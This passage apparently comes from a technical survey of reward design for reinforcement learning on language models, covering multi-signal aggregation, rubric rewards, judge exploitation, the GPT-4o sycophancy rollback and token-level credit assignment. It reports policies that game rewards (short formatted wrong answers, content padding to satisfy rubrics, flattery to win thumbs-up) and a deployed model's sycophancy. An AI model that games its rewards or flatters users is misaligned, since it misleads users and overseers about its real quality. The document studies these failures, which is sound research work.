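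Rewarding only success or failure is coarse, though. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight attempts, all eight fail in 66% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal. A designer can sample more attempts, choose easier tasks, or give partial credit for each photo renamed correctly. Partial credit reintroduces some of the usual risks, because a script that handles the easy camera perfectly and ignores the other one may earn most of the reward.

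The check can also measure the wrong thing. If all the test photos come from one camera, the script that failed the family in the earlier example gets a perfect score. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score without improving the code. These checks need to test the result the user wants, on cases the policy can't anticipate.

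Much of what people ask for has no such check. A program can't confirm that advice about a quarrel was wise, and Nie and colleagues cite the lack of verifiable rewards as one reason progress in social chat is hard to measure. Even for code, which is unusually easy to simulate, Cursor found that a test environment can reproduce the computer well but is much worse at reproducing a user who changes their mind halfway through. Where checks and simulations fall short, designers have to rely on signals from users, and the table compares the main ones.

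| Signal | How often it occurs | Delay | Main bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Rare; about 1 message in 1,000 for hearts at Meta | Seconds to minutes, often at the end of a chat | Favours warmth, flattery and farewells | Easy, by changing tone |
| Continuing the chat | Known for every message | Up to 10 minutes | Counts a user who got what they needed and left as a failure | Easy, by leaving something unfinished |
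| Accepting a suggestion | Known for every suggestion shown | Seconds | Favours safe, obvious suggestions | Moderate; showing fewer raises the rate |
| Edit that lasts | Known for every edit | About an hour or more | Misses bugs that nobody has noticed | Moderate; avoiding risky edits helps |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Only when the user writes again | Minutes to an hour | Misses users who give up silently | Moderate, by soothing the user or avoiding the task |
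| Click | About 3 in 100 views of an advertisement | Seconds | Favours curiosity over value | Easy, by exaggerating |
| Sale | Much rarer than a click | Minutes to weeks | Depends on price, product and audience | Harder, though pressure and false claims can work |
| Return to the product | Once per user | One to two weeks | Depends on habit and many other responses | Hard within one response |
| Checked task success | Every response, where a check exists | As long as the check takes to run | Covers only what the check tests | Hard if the check is thorough, easy if it is narrow |

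## Combining several signals into one reward

A product may collect hearts, ratings, lasting edits and test results, but training needs one number per response. The usual way to get it is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each signal $r_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds the results:

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

The weights look like a statement of priorities, but how much each signal matters in training also depends on how widely its scores vary.

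### Why the stated weights are not the real weights

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation is 2 for helpfulness scores and 0.5 for safety scores. After weighting, these become 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, a ratio of about 9 to 1 instead of the roughly 2 to 1 the designer intended. If the two signals are uncorrelated, safety accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the total reward.

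GRPO doesn't correct this, because it standardises the total after adding the signals. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that trains a model to turn music into programs, describes how high-variance components can then dominate the advantages regardless of the stated weights. Only the spread among answers to the same prompt counts, so a safety score that varies a lot between prompts can still have almost no influence if the answers to each prompt are about equally safe.

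Conflicting signals cause a different problem. Suppose response A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, while B scores 0 and 0.98. If both weights are 1, the totals are 1 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by that standard deviation, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, although the two are nearly tied. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this amplification of noise as a reason to standardise each signal separately.

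### Standardising each signal

The standard fix is to subtract each signal's group average and divide by its group standard deviation before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Helpfulness and safety now contribute spreads of 0.7 and 0.3, as the designer intended. In the brevity example, the two signals cancel, so both responses get an advantage of 0.

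In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a final step that standardises the advantages across the whole batch, which keeps them from growing with the number of signals. They also point out that the usual method loses information. Suppose there are two checks, and a group has two responses, one of which fails both. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other response passes one check or both. Standardising each check separately gives −2 and +2 when it passes both.

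However, standardising gives a signal the same spread in every group, even when there is little left to learn from it. Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the right format and 8 of the 16 are correct. The badly formatted response gets −3.87 for format, while a correct answer gets only +1 for correctness. If the badly formatted response is correct, its total under equal weights is −2.87, so training discourages a correct answer because of its format.

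*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by multiplying each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is how close the signal's batch average is to its maximum. If the whole batch has the pass rates above and $\gamma = 1$, the factor is 0.06 for format and 0.5 for correctness, and the response's total becomes +0.26. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, mostly with one training run per setting. If a signal can't improve any further but is still far from its maximum, its weight stays high for no benefit.

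The evidence on whether standardising helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with five runs per method, and average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. But Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *DVAO*, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length.

| Method | Accuracy | Within length limit |
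|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Add, then standardise | 39.0% | 96.4% |
| Standardise each signal, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

Standardising each signal without GDPO's extra batch step did no harm, which suggests that the step caused the harm. But Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without it. How well the method works probably depends on details of the setup that neither team has isolated.

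DVAO multiplies each standardised signal by its own spread again, giving it a weight of

$$\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the signal's standard deviation in the group. For the helpfulness and safety example these weights are 0.90 and 0.10, the same 9 to 1 as in the plain sum. What changes is the denominator, which adds up the separate spreads, so opposing signals can't shrink it. In the brevity example, the advantages become +0.01 and −0.01. DVAO therefore suits signals that already share a meaningful scale, such as pass rates from 0 to 1, but it doesn't help when one signal merely has larger units.

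### Signals that are easier to raise

Even when every signal is on the same scale, a policy will raise the easy ones first. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. None of the three signals was faulty. Once correct answers became rare, most groups of sampled answers contained few or none to learn from, which made recovery difficult.

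Their remedy updates the weights during training, raising them for signals that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. Format compliance was lower with adaptive weights, at 70.2% compared with 94.4% for fixed weights. A plain average of the accuracy, format and length scores would favour the fixed weights, 75.4 to 66.8, so someone still has to decide that accuracy matters more.

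Lowering the weight on the easy signal by hand works poorly. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

### Gates and constraints

A gate makes one signal count only when another is high enough:

$$r_k^{\text{gated}} = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

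The factor $\mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$ is 1 when the other signal, $r_l$, reaches the threshold $t$, and 0 when it falls short.

Liu and colleagues used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding brevity only in correct answers. The model scored 57.7% on AIME, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.1% when brevity was rewarded regardless of correctness. It exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time instead of 0.2%, but this was still far below the 85.6% before training. With this condition on the brevity reward, changing the weight on length also had the expected effect.

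Gates suit cases where one requirement clearly comes first and can be checked reliably. Meta's researchers suggested counting predicted love reactions only when helpfulness is high, which is also a gate but a less reliable one. Reward-model scores have no common zero across prompts, so a single threshold may be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Small scoring errors near the threshold can also add or remove the whole bonus.

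A constraint instead sets a limit $d$ on the average of some cost $C$, such as the rate of unsafe answers. Training maximises $r - \lambda C$ and adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes, where $\bar{C}$ is the latest average cost and $\eta$ is a step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

If the limit is 5%, the measured rate is 8% and $\eta$ is 10, the penalty rises by 0.3. It falls again when the rate drops below 5%. The designer sets a limit in units that people understand instead of guessing a weight. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty with fixed multipliers. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't solve a constrained problem, and in practice it is a weighted sum in which the penalties are subtracted.

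A constraint on an average also permits individual violations. A policy that gives a dangerous response one time in twenty still meets a 5% limit, so preventing behaviour that must never occur requires checking every response.

### Flattening gains at the top

In a weighted sum, an excellent score on one signal can make up for a terrible score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, addressed this by transforming each Bradley-Terry score before adding:

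$$u = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that is good enough on property $k$. The term $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the predicted chance of beating that reference on property $k$, so if the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance of beating it on every property.

Once a response is clearly good, the transform gives little extra reward for further improvement. For example, one response might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference model gives them equal probability and the KL coefficient is 1, the ideal policy under raw scores makes the better response 10 times as likely as the other. Under transformed scores, it is only 1.01 times as likely. This seems sensible because a reward model is unlikely to tell two such good responses apart.

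Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed leaving out the logarithm and using $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, which then stays between 0 and 1. They tested it with one reward at a time, but the transform could be applied to several. The table shows how each sum would score responses with different chances of beating the references on helpfulness and safety.

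| Helpfulness, safety | Raw scores | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 | 1.80 |
| 45%, 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 | 1.44 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| 1%, 99% | 0 | −4.62 | 1.00 |

The first two responses have the same combined raw score, but both transforms rank the balanced one higher. Only the log-sigmoid separates the last two, because its penalty keeps growing as a failure gets worse. It suits cases where every property must be acceptable. The sigmoid limits the effect of extreme scores in both directions, so it is more useful when the main worry is instability.

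Wang and colleagues set priorities by choosing reference values instead of weights, since a lower reference makes a property easier to satisfy. They used canned refusals as the reference for harmlessness alone, and the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers as the reference for helpfulness. At every level of KL divergence, models trained on the transformed sum improved on both properties more often than models trained on the best weighted sum.

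The sigmoid did better in the later experiments by Fu and colleagues. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and a very weak KL penalty, then had another language model compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's, correcting for length.

| Transform | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardising with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
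| Clipping to one deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because the running mean rises with the scores, which raises the ceiling too. A fixed ceiling did help. The table somewhat exaggerates the sigmoid's benefit because it compares the models at the end of training. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly gives the team more time to stop safely.

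The effect was also smaller under GRPO. The researchers attribute this to GRPO lacking PPO's second network, which large rewards can destabilise. Another likely reason is that GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If two responses score 5 and 6 points above the reference, the transform shrinks the gap between them to almost nothing, but dividing by the group's standard deviation widens it again, giving advantages of −1 and +1. With several signals, it is therefore better to transform each one, add them, and standardise only the total, because standardising each signal after the transform would undo much of the flattening.

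### Separate prompts for separate signals

Some signals don't need to share a scale because they apply to different prompts. A designer can score responses to mathematics prompts with an answer check and responses to advice prompts with a reward model. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so the units don't matter, and the number of prompts of each kind determines how much weight each signal gets. Each reward in Meta's love-reaction experiment also had its own prompts.

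This works when one signal is enough to judge a prompt. It doesn't settle conflicts within a single answer, such as when medical advice must be both useful and safe. Habits learned on one set of prompts can also spread to others, and the mix needs adjusting. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2022 Anthropic researchers trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, found that the policy exploited the harmlessness part, and changed the proportion of helpfulness data in response.

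### From a rubric to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had one language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and another judge the responses. The reward was the weighted share of the criteria that a response met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the photo-renaming script might look like this:

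| Criterion | Weight | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames photos by the date taken | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Handles photos from both cameras | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to run the script | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a backup | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids overwriting files | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.74** | **0.74** |

Script A skips half the family's photos and Script B works, yet they receive the same reward. Making the reward conditional on meeting the essential criteria would separate them. The pitfall criteria also give a response with no script a reward of 0.23, because it doesn't overwrite anything.

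Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than the fixed weights. To compare this with other rewards, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health prompts and scored it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
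| Same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a good answer accounts for most of the improvement over a bare rating, and the rubric adds about four more points. HealthBench somewhat favours rubrics because it is scored with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions without this bias, the rubric's relative advantage over the bare rating was 7%. The experiment didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

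A reward model can learn from comparisons and attribute ratings together. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on both, and it outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics solutions whose final answers are right.

### How policies exploit model judges

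*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. A bias that raises every response's score equally cancels out in GRPO. The harmful biases are those a policy can trigger, for instance by writing more or flattering.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals during training, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

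Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. Writing each requirement as its own criterion should reduce the first kind of error.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger judge, models marking against the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models judging overall quality without it preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria check for particular content, so adding content raises the score, and the rubric doesn't penalise false statements that its writer didn't foresee.

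Using a different part of the rubric at each training step makes the rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same subset for every response in a group. Late in training, a stronger judge scored an 8-billion-parameter model at 57.4% on science questions when it was trained with half the criteria removed, against 50.4% with the full rubric. But the full-rubric run had reached 67.5% earlier, so stopping it then would have helped more than dropout did. Dropout is also less effective when criteria overlap. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, so the team also tried dropping similar criteria together. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training, and a designer could use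 both methods.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one from 2 May that also describes its training loop.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The combined model did well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided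 to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

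These events are well established, since OpenAI was describing its own actions and test results, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the reward weights or reports retraining the model without the new signal. The first post also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so it is unclear how much of the signal's use was new.

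The explanation is arithmetically plausible. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and two changes each shift the gap by 0.3 points in the flattering answer's favour. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, so testing them separately would not reveal that together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

Later accounts from other developers, such as Meta's of its chatbot's abrupt goodbyes and Cursor's of its agent's needless questions, identify causes more precisely.

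OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and live trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and live trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. On the reward itself, it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

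## Dividing credit among the words of one response

A reward model or a test usually supplies one number for a whole response, after the last token. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per response.

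Suppose the assistant sends the photo-renaming script with this explanation: "The script reads the date from each photo. It works with every camera. Run it from the folder that holds your pictures." The middle sentence is false, and the response gets a low score. Ideally, training would make that sentence less likely and leave the other two alone, but the score doesn't show which sentence lowered it.

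### One action or many

One way to set up the problem treats the whole response as a single action, which makes it a contextual bandit. If $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, meaning the reward the designer expected, the update is

$$(R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\nabla$ marks the change in parameters that raises the probability fastest. The two sides are equal because the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. Every token therefore gets the same multiplier, $R-b$. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, often uses a running average of past rewards as the baseline.

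The alternative is to treat each token as an action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its value $V(s_t)$ is the average final reward the current policy would earn from there. If the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A false claim has a negative advantage because it lowers the expected reward.

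*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the token version. GRPO has no estimate of the value of a partial response, so it uses the group average, an estimate of $V(s_0)$, at every position. Every token therefore has the same advantage, $R - V(s_0)$.

This shared multiplier is noisy but correct on average. If a harmless phrase appears equally often in good and bad responses, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. But in a group of eight responses, three of the four that contain the phrase may be bad by chance, and training then discourages it. More samples reduce this noise, and a good estimate of each token's effect would reduce it faster.

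### How PPO computes token advantages

PPO trains its second network to predict the final reward from each partial response. It then combines the changes in these predictions. With no discounting of later rewards, the formula is

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{t'-t}\big[r_{t'} + V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big]$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at token $t'$, which is zero for every token but the last if we ignore the KL penalty. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage depends only on the change in prediction at that token. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the actual reward minus the network's prediction just before the token.

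The table treats each sentence of the explanation as one step. The final reward is 0.3, and the group average is 0.6. The GRPO figures are the values before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Sentence | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the date (true) | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Works with every camera (false) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
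| Run it from the folder (true) | 0.2 | 0.3 (actual) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

GRPO penalizes all three sentences equally. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ doesn't penalize the last sentence, because the value network already predicted a low reward by then, but it still penalizes the first. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO penalizes only the false sentence.

The last column is only as accurate as the network's predictions. If the network still predicted 0.7 after the false sentence, that sentence would get an advantage of 0 and the harmless one after it would get −0.4. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried four values of $\lambda$ on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each reduction, which suggests that relying on the predictions hurt more than removing noise helped.

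### Splitting a reward model's score

A reward model reads the whole response before scoring it, so its internal calculations may show which tokens mattered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal state behind the score, to divide the score among tokens. The method averages the last layer's weights over its attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ gets the reward $\alpha_t r$, where $r$ is the score of the whole response.

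Attention weights indicate how much each token mattered, but not whether it helped. They are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. Suppose a response has three sentences with weights of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the second is false. A score of 0.3 is then divided into +0.06, +0.18 and +0.06, and the false sentence gets the largest reward. Subtracting 1 from all the reward model's scores would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but give that sentence the largest penalty. PPO's value network can correct much of this error by learning how much reward usually follows each point in a response.

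RED, short for reward redistribution, can give tokens in the same response opposite signs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's existing score layer at every token instead of only the last. A token's reward is the change in the running score:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

This requires no retraining and no new labels. If the running score is 0.6 for the prompt alone and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 after the three sentences, their rewards are +0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, as in the last column of the table.

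But ordinary training compares only the scores of complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give partial responses arbitrary scores. In practice, though, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found on 50 prompts that partial scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the final score after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The early figure matters more for credit assignment, since a late partial score is based on most of the same text as the final score.

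Reward models can also learn to give meaningful running scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows one such model scoring answers to "What is the capital of Italy?". In the answer "It is Rome", the score dips during the first two words and rises sharply at "Rome". Adding "also known as The City of Love" to a correct answer lowers the score.

Li and colleagues report that RED consistently improved on PPO, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. On question answering, RED raised the reward-model score for all three base models. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. Subtracting losses from wins gives:

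| Base model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.5 | +5.0 |

By this measure, RED helped the oldest model a great deal and the two newer ones hardly at all. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the token rewards while keeping their total fixed, and RED still beat a single reward at the end of the response. RED may tolerate errors in the token rewards, or some of its benefit may come from something other than assigning credit to the right tokens.

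### When splitting a score changes the goal

Extra rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind that doesn't. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count and is usually 1 within a single response. Each potential is then added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for the guarantee: the potential must be zero at the end, and $\gamma$ must be the same discount that the learner uses for its rewards. The total then changes only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the best response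 stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best policy unless further assumptions hold.

RED meets these conditions. Its potential is the running score for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, even if the partial scores are meaningless. Bad partial scores can still slow learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms that learn values, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. A good potential therefore gives training a head start, but training has to correct the errors that a bad one introduces.

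Attention-based credit has a similar proof that relies on a stronger assumption. Chan and colleagues treat the rest of the response as fixed once its beginning is known, which is true if the policy always picks its most likely token. During training the policy samples tokens, so the first sentence's share of the reward depends on text that hasn't been generated yet. The false second sentence lowers both the final score and the first sentence's reward. PPO doesn't count that loss against the second sentence, because it credits a token only with rewards that come at or after it. Chan and colleagues suggest averaging over possible continuations to extend the proof, but the averaged potential would change as the policy learns. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply to a potential that changes during training, and recommends freezing it.

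A bonus for every good step has no such guarantee. If each true sentence earns an extra 0.1, an answer with ten true sentences gets 0.6 more than one with four, even if four were enough. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay finishing.

### Asking people, or scoring each step

Another option is to ask people which part of a response was wrong. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted phrases they liked or disliked and gave reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and the versions before and after each edit became a preference pair. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices between two responses. That gap corresponds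 to winning about 73% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The extra labels added only 9% to annotation time.

Annotators showed negligible agreement on exactly which words to mark, partly because they weren't asked to mark every fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues also found low agreement on the boundaries of errors in their earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Human labels are therefore probably more reliable for sentences than for tokens. A user who replies that the script skipped one camera gives a similar clue about where the response went wrong, without any annotation.

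For mathematics and proofs, the natural unit of credit is a step of reasoning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and all the steps so far. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.1, the last step probably contains the mistake. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the ideal signal for a failed proof as positive for the valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards, because the proof has already failed.

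Dividing a step's reward further can make training worse. *ProCredit* (2026), which trains agents to complete tasks, compared giving each turn's progress reward to the whole turn with spreading it evenly over the turn's tokens. Rewarding whole turns gave a task completion rate 8.3 percentage points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. The two methods did equally well at 35 billion parameters. Spreading the reward added no information about which tokens helped, so it only diluted the reward.

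### What finer credit has gained

There is a good case for giving every token in a short response the same credit. Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action, with a version that learned a separate baseline for each partial response. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference answers.

| Task and model | Whole response | Each token |
|---|---|---|
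| Summaries, Pythia | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3% | 52.3% |

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that noise matters less in RLHF than in most reinforcement learning, because a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Responses in the Llama dialogue runs averaged only 47 and 39 tokens. PPO did worse still on that task, at 32.0%, but its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, so something besides credit assignment may have gone wrong in that run.

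Splitting the reward can help even with short text, if the split is reliable. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxicity in texts of at most 48 tokens. One version got a single reward at the end, and the other got a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in measured toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of reward placement. Average worst-case toxicity over four samples was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. However, toxicity is unusually easy to locate, and a detector can score an unfinished text almost as well as a finished one.

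More recent methods keep GRPO's advantage but multiply it by a different weight for each token. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit. These methods don't add a potential, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover them, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced each token in turn with a blank and measured how much the model's probabilities for the final answer changed. They gave more weight to tokens whose replacement changed the probabilities more. With a 7-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, GRPO's average benchmark score was 51.3. Weighting the tokens this way raised the average to 53.7, while random weights lowered it slightly, to 51.1.

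Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ran a similar comparison on general instructions. Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate $d_t$, the effect on the score of making the token at position $t$ more likely. For a response with $T$ tokens and advantage $A$, the weight is

$$w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau)$$

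The softmax function turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1, and $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. Tokens that seem to raise the score get more weight in a good response, and tokens that seem to lower it get more weight in a bad one. Suppose the photo explanation has an advantage of −1, $d$ is 0, −1 and 0 for its three sentences, and $\tau = 1$. If we treat each sentence as one token, the advantages become −0.64, −1.73 and −0.64. Training still discourages the true sentences, but less than the false one.

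The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several methods and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% |
| RED | 13.2% |
| P2T, which estimates the effect of replacing each token | 36.4% |
| DATC | 49.6% |
| DATC with its weights shuffled among the tokens | 32.6% |

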